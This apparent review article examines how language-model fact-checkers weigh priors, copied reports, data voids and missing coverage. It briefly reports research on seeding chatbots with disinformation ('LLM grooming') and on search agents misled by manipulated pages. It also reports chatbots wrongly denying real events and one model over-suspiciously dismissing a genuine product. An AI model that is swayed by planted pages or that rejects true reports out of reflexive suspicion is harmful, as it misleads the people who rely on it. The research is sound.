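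A detector's precision falls as its target becomes rarer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical detector that stops 90% of attempts at deception and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are justified, and the detector's error rate on harmless interactions would have to fall to 0.1% to bring precision back to about 47%. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, which can raise the base rate among the cases checked. A verifier could similarly check only claims that readers had questioned.

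Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that precision, the share of "false" verdicts that are correct, depends on how common false claims are, while ROC measures do not. A verifier can therefore have an excellent ROC score and still be wrong in most of its "false" verdicts if false claims are rare.

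### Do models update their beliefs coherently?

A good prior is useful only if the model combines it correctly with evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both long superseded. The models were given different kinds of evidence with science questions, trivia and school maths problems, and gave a confidence level for each answer. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

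| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Correct passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct passage with some false sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False passage | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage about a different question | 86.1% | 70% |

The models' confidence rose with a correct passage and fell with a false one, as it should. An irrelevant passage shouldn't change confidence, but it lowered GPT-4o's confidence slightly more than a false passage did. Passages from a completely different field affected the models less. This is a problem for verifiers, because a search for the dam burst tends to return passages about other dams. GPT-3.5-turbo had a more serious problem with false evidence in maths, where its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

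This is a loose test of Bayes' rule because the models rated their confidence in whatever answer they gave. A false passage could make them switch answers, so the confidence ratings before and after the passage may be for different answers.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) fixed the alternatives in advance. For example, they measured the probability a model gave to Shakespeare and to Jane Austen being someone's favourite author, before and after the person mentioned preferring "social observers". They also measured the model's probability that a fan of each author would make that remark. They used these likelihoods in Bayes' rule to calculate how much the remark should change the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and compared the result with the actual change.

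Larger models were more coherent. The correlation between expected and actual changes was 0.48 for a very small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. However, every model updated its probabilities too little. The Qwen model's log-odds moved on average by only 0.48 for each unit that Bayes' rule required. A verifier with the same weakness would lower the dam's probability from 20% to 12% after an empty search, rather than to 6%.

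Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-reacted. They tested only models without chat training, so current verifiers may behave differently. A developer could find out by having a verifier estimate the prior, the two likelihoods and the final probability separately. *BASIL* (2025) does this to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

People often neglect base rates when they have striking evidence about a particular case. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did this about as much as people do. It also notes that presenting the figures as counts helps both people and models. This is consistent with Mandel's success in teaching analysts to divide an imagined population into groups. A verifier's instructions could therefore give the prior as "10 of the last 1,000 such posts were true" rather than "1%".

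*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports better results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were told about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. Both models' second estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own figures. But in at least 99% of trials, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If no nurse performs surgery, the surgeon must be the doctor whatever the prior was, so the task barely tested whether the models could use a base rate.

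The order of the questions also affected the answers, though it shouldn't have. When Claude estimated the likelihoods first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%, but when it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%. Both models also condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned as they did. A developer who uses one model to grade another's use of base rates should check whether the grader condemns reasoning it uses itself, at least when the base rates concern social groups.

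### When a model's beliefs conflict with a retrieved page

In May 2024, a search engine's AI-written answers recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. The model had taken this advice from a forum joke and a satirical article. Pham and Tran (2026) use this case in *Don't Pick a Winner* to introduce the question of what a model should do when a page it retrieves contradicts its prior knowledge.

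Models respond inconsistently when evidence conflicts with their beliefs. According to research summarised in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), they accept coherent evidence against their beliefs but resist mixed evidence, especially about popular facts. The order of the documents also matters. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the confirming evidence came first rather than last.

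Pham and Tran asked models factual questions and varied only the facts supplied with each one. They subtracted the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so abstaining scored zero. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that followed the supplied facts or let the model decide whether to follow them scored between 64 and 72 when the facts were right, but between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Methods that relied on the model's memory avoided such low scores but scored lower when the facts were right.

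They prove that no fixed rule for choosing between the supplied text and the model's own answer can be best in every setting, because the right choice depends on how often the text is correct there. The size of the disagreement between the two doesn't help, since a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong. They tested one method that gives the text more weight when the disagreement is larger, and found that the disagreement was about the same whether or not the model's own answer was right.

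In Pham and Tran's alternative, the user states how often the supplied text is right. The system estimates a probability for each possible answer, adjusts it for this prior if the answer came from the text, and answers only if the highest resulting probability exceeds 50%. Pham and Tran trained the system on data in which 25% of the texts were fully correct. If a user lowers that figure to 5%, an answer from the text needs an unadjusted probability above 86% to pass, instead of 50%. With a lower prior, the system therefore needs stronger evidence to accept the text's answer, but it can still accept it. The system scored 45 with Qwen, compared with 29 for the best existing method.

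The method did less well outside the data it was built on. With Llama-3.1-8B, on a different set of documents, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, which Qwen knew little about, it scored 2, compared with 11 for simply reading the text. The user also has to know how often the text is right, which raises the comparison-class problem again, because that figure is very different for a news agency's pages and a page of copied blog posts.

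### Plausibility, memory and style

A model without a search tool can still judge whether a claim sounds true, but it may be relying on memory or style more than on plausibility. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly, but only 49% of later ones. Judging by plausibility should work about as well on new claims as on old ones, so the drop suggests that the model had remembered many of the answers, although the later claims may also have been harder.

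*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all since superseded, on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. All five models made more mistakes on claims stated as facts, like the dam story, than on claims expressed as opinions.

The probability a language model gives a sentence is an imperfect prior because it partly measures familiarity. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine datasets. The probability of the claim's wording worked better for popular subjects and failed on the rarest ones. A low probability for the sentence about the school might therefore mean only that the model had rarely seen the village's name. Asking the models for a score worked a little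 better, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.72 compared with 0.69. Adding search results raised the average to 0.78.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the probabilities language models assign to sentences don't reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones. In one set of sentence pairs, the impossible event involved words more closely related to the rest of the sentence than the possible event did. Mistral-Nemo gave the possible event the higher probability in only 31% of those pairs, which is worse than guessing.

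Style can mislead models too. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) changed the style of news articles but not their facts. Three small models were much less accurate on the rewritten articles but just as confident.

A verifier needs a way to tell when its unaided judgment is reliable. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that models' stated confidence was consistently too high, and combined two other signals, certainty and consistency. Certainty is how strongly the model's output probabilities favour "true" over "false". To measure consistency, the researchers had the model explain the claim once assuming it was true and once assuming it was false, and checked how far the explanations contradicted each other. For example, a model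 that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia will mention Canberra in both explanations of the claim that Sydney is the capital.

The combined signal of certainty and consistency was better calibrated, meaning that confidence matched accuracy more closely. On one set of scientific claims, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average calibration error from 24 points to 13. The researchers used the signal to decide how much the model should search. The model answered from memory when certainty and consistency were both high, and searched repeatedly when both were low. With GPT-4o, this method scored 0.76 out of 1 for recognising false claims on the hardest benchmark, compared with 0.68 for the best of four other systems.

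Skipping the search when the model is confident saves searches on settled facts, but it is risky for breaking news. A model's training data does not cover last night, so if the model is confident that no dam burst then, the confidence can only come from its prior. The system might then skip the search that could correct the model. A developer should have the system search for every claim about recent events, however confident the model is.

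### Do priors punish surprising truths?

News is often about improbable events, so a verifier that relies on priors may reject the stories that matter most. In 2009, the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A verifier that assigned a low probability to celebrity gossip and gave its verdict immediately would have wrongly rejected the report.

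Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested whether models are more likely to call real news fake when it is about entertainment. Four models read real articles from a collection of mostly entertainment news and judged, without searching, whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 12.1% of the articles about subjects such as politics and crime. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely made this mistake and showed no comparable gap. Rewriting 50 of the entertainment articles in a more serious style left DeepSeek's error rate at 10% and raised GPT-5.2's from 22% to 32%, so style alone probably doesn't explain the distrust.

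If gossip is false more often than political news, even a perfect reasoner with no search tool would reject more true gossip, so the gap doesn't prove that the models' priors were wrong. But DeepSeek's tendency to reject entertainment articles helped it very little, since it recognised only 51% of the fake ones. When Lai prompted it to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker, its false alarms fell by about half and it recognised 54% of the fakes. The same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2.

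In a sample of 85 of the two models' mistakes, about 41% of the explanations treated private life as impossible to verify, and 32% treated entertainment journalism as less trustworthy. The first error is over-closure, which here means calling a story fake because nobody can verify it. The second uses too broad a comparison class, judging a story by its genre and ignoring the record of the outlet that published it.

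One reply to the objection is that the prior should determine how much evidence a claim needs, but not the verdict itself. Suppose the dam story starts at 1% and the school story at 60%, and a verifier calls a claim supported once it reaches 95%. The evidence for the dam story must be about 1,900 times as probable if the story is true as if it is false. For the school story, this likelihood ratio need only be about 13. A post from another resident, with a ratio of 5, would raise the school story to 88% but the dam story to only 5%. A major news agency very rarely reports a disaster that didn't happen, so its report might have a ratio near 1,900 and be enough by itself. Under this rule, a low prior would delay acceptance of a real disaster only until the first report that reliable.

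Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify the same restraint about calling claims false. A claim with a prior probability of 1% is 99% likely to be false, so a verifier that refuted every claim with a prior below 10% would refute the dam story without searching. It would also refute every report of a real dam burst. The reasons for searching first are practical. A search takes little effort and would probably find reports of a real disaster near a city, and the 1% depends on a debatable choice of comparison class.

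Searching helps much less when coverage is poor. Suppose someone claims that the village council voted to ban bicycles, and that 5% of such claims prove true. With the school's likelihood ratio of 0.92, an empty search lowers the probability only to 4.6%. Nearly all the evidence against the claim therefore concerns other claims, not this council. "Refuted" would suggest that the verifier had found evidence about the vote. NEI, with a note that such claims are seldom true, would describe the evidence more accurately.

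## Can language models tell independent confirmation from repetition?

The calculation for the dam story assumed that a second resident's post was new evidence, but it would not be if that resident had just repeated the first post. Similarly, ten newspapers may report a dam burst because one agency sent them all the same story, in which case an error by the agency would appear in all ten.

Suppose the dam story has a 20% chance of being true before any reports, or odds of 0.25, and each report is four times as likely when the story is true as when it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4), which gives odds of 16 and a probability of about 94%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the newspapers would have printed them whether or not the first was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds then rise only to 1, a probability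 of 50%.

Many reports fall between these extremes. For example, an editor may phone the fire brigade before printing an agency's story. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) model such cases in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their model, several reports draw on one source that may be wrong, and each report can add an error of its own. They measure dependence as the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The table applies their model to three reports that all say the dam burst. Each is right 80% of the time, so each would have a likelihood ratio of 4 by itself.

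| Correlation between the reports | Likelihood ratio of all three | Probability of the dam burst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 9.1 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 58% |
| 1 (copies) | 4 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of what the second and third reports would have added.

The same holds for silence. If one outlet's silence halves the odds, three independent silences divide them by eight, leaving a probability of about 3%. If all three outlets rely on one agency for such news, the odds halve only once, leaving a probability of about 11%. A verifier that refutes claims below 10% would refute the dam story in the first case but not in the second.

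Circular reporting makes it harder to see that sources depend on each other. A blog posts the dam story, a news site cites the blog, and the blogger then adds a link to the news site as confirmation. A reader finds two sources, but both rely on the blogger's original claim. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how AI research agents use sources, uses the term "citation laundering" for the false appearance of corroboration created when several citations share one weak origin.

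### Tracing a story to its origin

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many articles' near-copies. With help from an AI assistant, they labelled 150 of the matched pairs. Of these, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

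A human checker can trace a story through links and credits, such as "according to local media", that lead back towards an earlier report. Shared wording suggests copying, and a shared mistake, such as the same misspelling of the dam's name, suggests it more strongly. Timestamps show which report came first, although the earliest page a search finds may be a copy. In the groups of copies that Metales and colleagues found, the earliest article was often an agency's story on a client's site.

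The most useful question is who saw the event. If every article about the dam quotes the same unnamed resident, together they provide at most one witness. An article with its own photographs and an interview with a named fire officer probably adds evidence, if the officer is real.

Software detects repetition best when the copies share wording. Metales and colleagues' first detector compares overlapping five-word sequences. It recognised 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the agency's credit and cutting the end. But it recognised none of the 600 rewrites by three language models, which rewrote 200 articles each.

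Their second detector lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in an article and calculates what share of them is missing from an earlier article on the same subject. If the share is below 40%, it treats the later article as a copy. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 11 of 63 articles that real outlets had based on a shared source. Journalists who rework an agency story usually add names and figures of their own, so their articles look independent even if the central claim still comes from the agency.

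*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Rahadi to estimate which documents drew on which, then calculate an effective number of independent sources. Such a system might count ten articles about the dam as 1.3 independent sources. Someone, or another tool, would still have to find out whether the fire officer exists.

### Data voids and the dispute over seeding

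Tracing claims to their sources matters most in a data void, where credible sources have published so little that a few coordinated sites can dominate the search results. Chatbots that search the web can encounter data voids, just as people can.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, the chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that these sites republish material from others, including Russian state media, instead of writing their own stories. 150 of them repeating a claim may therefore provide no more evidence than the one outlet they copied. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, had warned a month earlier that the network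 was probably meant more to manipulate AI models than to attract human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of LLM grooming. The researchers, working from Manchester and Bern, gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers attribute such references to gaps in credible coverage. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test with similar results. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checks.

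A third measurement is closer to the lower figures. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, questioned four assistants on 20 claims from Russian disinformation campaigns. Between 1.5% and 4.6% of the citations the researchers could rate went to low-credibility sites. The assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on this topic, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. A citation doesn't show that the assistant repeated the page's story, since it may have cited the page to reject it.

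The audits used different questions and different chatbots, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't establish what causes the problem. Seeding and thin coverage can also work together, because seeded copies have less credible reporting to compete with when coverage is thin. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing stories that the network pushed equally hard but credible outlets covered to different degrees. If chatbots repeated only the poorly covered stories, more reporting would help. If they repeated both kinds, developers would need to filter out the network.

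Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that reach chatbots because fringe outlets have repeated them so widely. The network's intentions matter less to a verifier, because the many pages share an origin either way. The verifier should count them as about one source, then consider who else would have reported the story. If ten obscure sites describe a deadly dam burst and no news agency does, the lack of agency coverage is still evidence against the story.

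### Do models prefer better sources?

Vykopal and colleagues' full test covered 100 claims about health, climate change, US politics, local matters and the war in Ukraine. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. The table gives the results for the assistants, which are now out of date.

| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to sites with low credibility | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
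|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 4% |

GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity only 6, which gave GPT-5 more chances to include a bad one. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, 86% of its citations went to credible sites, compared with 70% when it didn't. But these percentages don't measure independence, so an assistant that cited five respectable newspapers carrying the same agency story would score 100%.

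Repetition can also weaken a model's preference for good sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 older open-weight models on conflicting information about fictional people, places and things. The models generally preferred information from government bodies and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users. But when the paper set one government source against social media, showing one user's information twice shifted the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the two copies to different users raised the shift only to 34 points. Naming both users above a single copy shifted the preference by only 6 points.

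The models responded mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it. Both kinds of repetition were enough to reverse the preference for the government source. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the answers its original version gave when nothing was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% in the two comparisons they highlight.

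Schlichtkrull argues that agents need source criticism, the historian's practice of investigating who produced a document and why before relying on it, which has much in common with lateral reading. In his test with invented documents, models without help passed on 89% of the documents to users. A sentence refuting the document cut this to 39% on average, a critical description of the source cut it to 15%, and the two together cut it to 5%. The source description worked better than the refutation for every model, perhaps because it gave a reason to distrust the whole document. Schlichtkrull supplied the descriptions, so the test shows that models use such a warning when they have one, but not whether they could research and write it themselves.

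CrEst avoids that research by estimating credibility from agreement. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, represent each retrieved document as a point, with similar documents close together, and assume that an unseen true document lies somewhere among them. If the documents' errors are independent, the average squared distance between two documents is the sum of their squared distances from the truth. With three documents A, B and C, a program can then solve for A's error:

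$$\text{error}_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{AB} + d_{AC} - d_{BC})$$

Here *d* is the average squared distance between two documents, and a smaller error means higher credibility. The formula fails if A and B are copies, because the distance between them is 0 and both are equally far from C, which makes A's estimated error 0 regardless of its content. A false story with one copy would look perfectly credible, and a true report that contradicted it would look less credible. Other documents in the set could reduce this mistake but wouldn't remove its cause.

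CrEst often helps on ordinary questions. On one set of questions, one version raised accuracy from 60% to 63% for Mistral 7B and from 49% to 70% for Gemma 7B, although it lowered Gemma's accuracy from 27% to 23% on another set. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable. They consider that situation rare, but it is to be expected in a data void.

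Newer search agents differ greatly in how easily manipulated pages mislead them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recommended something because of such pages in their search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. A defensive prompt lowered Gemini's rate only to 24.6%.

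With Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one source made little difference. But when the manipulated pages seemed independent of one another, the rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. That increase would be sensible if the pages really were independent, but the agent mistakenly inferred this from appearances. Chen and colleagues call for tools that check whether sources are independent.

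Suspicion can also cause errors. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. In 8 of 10 cases with no manipulated pages, it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. A fact-checker this suspicious might reject the first true reports of a burst dam.

### Do models discount copied reports?

Metales and colleagues tested this directly with 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could check them against its memory. Each report came from a different invented outlet. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted as true.

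| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

If a model fully discounted copies, its second and fourth figures would match its first. None of the four models did this. Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmation and mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed almost any single report, so copies could do little to increase its belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more careful with identical text, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and a language model can produce such rewordings in seconds.

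The note also had too large an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three copies of one report provide no more evidence than the report alone, so the model's acceptance rate should have stayed near 64%. It fell to zero for both true and false claims. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false. A verifier that did this would reject a true report of a dam burst because several newspapers had credited the same agency.

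Stronger models can recognise dependence and still ignore it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* using medical trials, which often lead to several papers. In one case, the initial evidence came from STRIVE, a trial of a migraine drug. When GPT-5.5 had to choose which of two further papers was independent, a later one about STRIVE or one about a separate trial, it was right all ten times. But when it had to combine the evidence in a separate conversation, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration all five times.

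GPT-5.5 made the same mistake with two other treatments, although it always recognised an exact repeat as a duplicate. In two further cases, it made the mistake four times out of five, but telling it to group papers by trial eliminated the error. The same instruction did not help two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. The test covers only a few treatments, but it suggests that a verifier should group reports by origin as a separate step and give the groups to the judge.

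Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to "count each source once" can make its answers less accurate. They gave newer models six reports from two sources, along with figures for how reliable and how dependent the reports were, so the correct probability was known. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which meant discarding good evidence when reports from the same source erred independently. In those cases, both models' answers were almost exactly right without the instruction and typically off by about 21 percentage points with it. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent, but it made the model more accurate when the later reports added nothing.

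A news agency's second story about the dam, from a reporter who has just reached the valley, is new evidence even though it comes from the same agency. A verifier therefore needs to check what each report adds. Shao and colleagues gave their models the degree of dependence in the prompt, but a page of search results never states it. A verifier also can't simply trust a page's own account of its origins. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim.

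Removing copies before the judge sees them is more promising. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles, used both of their detectors to find copies, and showed the judge one report from each group of copies. Without this step, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and 34% when they were rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount on false claims, but its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 points.

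A simple rule that accepts any story with two apparently separate origins works much worse. If a detector recognises 92% of copies, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. Someone spreading a false story could therefore beat the rule by publishing more copies. The detectors also can't help when two outlets agree to publish the same lie in separately written articles, a problem that Metales and colleagues leave unsolved.

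All these experiments gave the models reports to count. To test whether models give less weight to silence from outlets that share a source, researchers would have to tell a verifier that three outlets have published nothing about the dam and, in half the cases, that all three rely on one agency. With the figures used earlier, the verifier should answer about 3% when it isn't told about the agency and about 11% when it is. A model that answered 3% both times would be making the same mistake as one that counts copies as confirmation.

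## Where does missing coverage mislead?

Even a verifier that counted silent outlets correctly would be wrong about a true event if it could find no reports. The event may be too recent for the model or the search index, or it may have happened somewhere that few outlets cover. Publishers may have reported it but blocked AI software from their pages. Newsrooms may also ignore the subject, or a government may keep it out of the news. Each of these makes an event less likely to appear in search results, and some are much easier to detect than others.

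### Events newer than the model's data

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *Wired* asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. They were the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) quotes Perplexity's answer that the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Perplexity added that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

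*Wired* attributed the errors to old training data, which for ChatGPT ended in September 2024. That data could not cover a raid in January 2026, so the denial could be based only on how improbable the raid seemed.

Columbia University's Tow Center, which wrote the CJR article, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames the software that decides when to search. More reports had appeared by then, which may have helped, but judging by the other two chatbots' answers, there was probably already enough to find on the first morning.

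A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it. If the system flagged the question because the event sounded incredible, it searched less for an answer that needed more checking.

Chatbots have also denied events that every major outlet was reporting. In September 2025, a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. CBS News found a dozen posts from the next day in which Grok stated that Kirk was alive. Perplexity's bot on X called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about it was fabricated. NDTV's *AI chatbots fuel confusion following Charlie Kirk's killing* reports that Grok also dismissed an authentic video of the shooting as a "meme edit". The posts don't show whether either bot had searched.

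Another of Grok's denials had a different cause. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 160 people, most of them children. Some users claimed that a news photograph of the destruction came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes how Grok repeated this for hours and called the media reports a hoax. Grok had accepted false counter-evidence from accounts that gave no source, rather than inferring anything from silence. A rule that requires counter-evidence before a verifier can refute a claim would have prevented the error only if it also required the verifier to check that evidence.

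Time is the easiest of these problems to fix. A verifier can compare the date of the alleged event with its own training cutoff, and search whenever the event is later. It can also check that the search index is current by looking for another event in the same city last night, such as a football match. If it finds the score, the index is probably recent enough to contain a report of a burst dam.

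### Places and languages with few reports

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two language models write 92 news stories that each contained errors, then split the stories into 1,337 claims. Some stories covered national or international news, like the Paris Olympics, and others covered local news, like a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts. When given claims from its own stories, GPT-4o, now long superseded, failed on 39% of those from national and international news and 80% of those from local news.

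In about nine in ten of its failures, GPT-4o gave no verdict. Yao and colleagues counted these as failures, along with correct verdicts given for a wrong reason. The model had no search tool in this test, so the gap shows how much less it knew about local news and that it usually declined to guess.

GPT-4o guessed more often once it had up to five Google results for each of the 697 claims from its own stories, as the table shows.

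| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| None | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Searching helped GPT-4o reject false claims but made it worse on true ones. It called 24 of the 165 true claims false with search, compared with 4 without it. Irrelevant search results were the most common cause of wrong verdicts.

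Google returned no results for 114 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of these, and 64 of the verdicts were right. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty list under the search results heading served as a cue that the claim was false. They object to such guesses, even correct ones, because a fact-checker has to be credible.

This is close to an inference from silence, but there is no sign that the model took coverage into account. About three-quarters of all the claims were false, so a model that answered "false" after every empty search would have appeared fairly accurate.

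Models also do worse on claims from poorer countries. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 fact-checked claims in 47 languages. None of the models had a search tool, and all have since been superseded. The researchers compared 1,000 claims about the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, with 1,000 about the Global South. When they gave definite verdicts, five of the models were 6% to 12% less accurate on the Southern claims. The larger models were mostly more cautious on these claims, giving definite verdicts 22% to 28% less often, while two of the smaller ones, Llama-7B and Llama-13B, gave them only about 12% less often. Language mattered less, with accuracy at most 4.3% lower on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones.

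A verifier is right to be cautious when it knows little, although this leaves people in these countries with fewer answers. A verifier with a search tool might lose that caution, as GPT-4o did.

A verifier's prior can also be wrong when a claim concerns an unfamiliar place. Saturday is a school day in Iran, as the EBU article points out, but after the Minab strike many social media users argued that so many children were unlikely to have been at school on a Saturday. The argument was reasonable for someone who knew only European or American schools. A verifier trained mostly on English text could easily make the same mistake, so it should check such assumptions before counting them against a claim.

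Coverage can shrink without anyone noticing. *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper column by Goldberg, warned that many people still expect the local coverage they had before so many local outlets closed. The earlier claim about a factory fire in a medium-sized town had a prior of 20% and four links of 0.8, so an empty search lowers its probability to 13%. If the town's paper has closed, and the chance that anyone publishes a report drops from 0.8 to 0.25, the same search lowers it only to 18%. A model that learned about the town from old articles may reason as if the paper still exists.

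### Reports that a verifier can't open

A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of its site. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025* checked these files for 100 leading news sites in the United States and Britain. It distinguishes programs that collect training data from those that fetch pages while a chatbot answers a question, and only the second kind could find last night's news.

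Of the 100 sites, 71% blocked at least one program used for live search, according to Search Engine Journal. About half (49%) blocked OpenAI's search crawler, 40% blocked the program that opens pages for ChatGPT users, and only 17% blocked Perplexity's equivalent of that program. Two verifiers running the same query could therefore have quite different coverage, depending on which company's tools they use.

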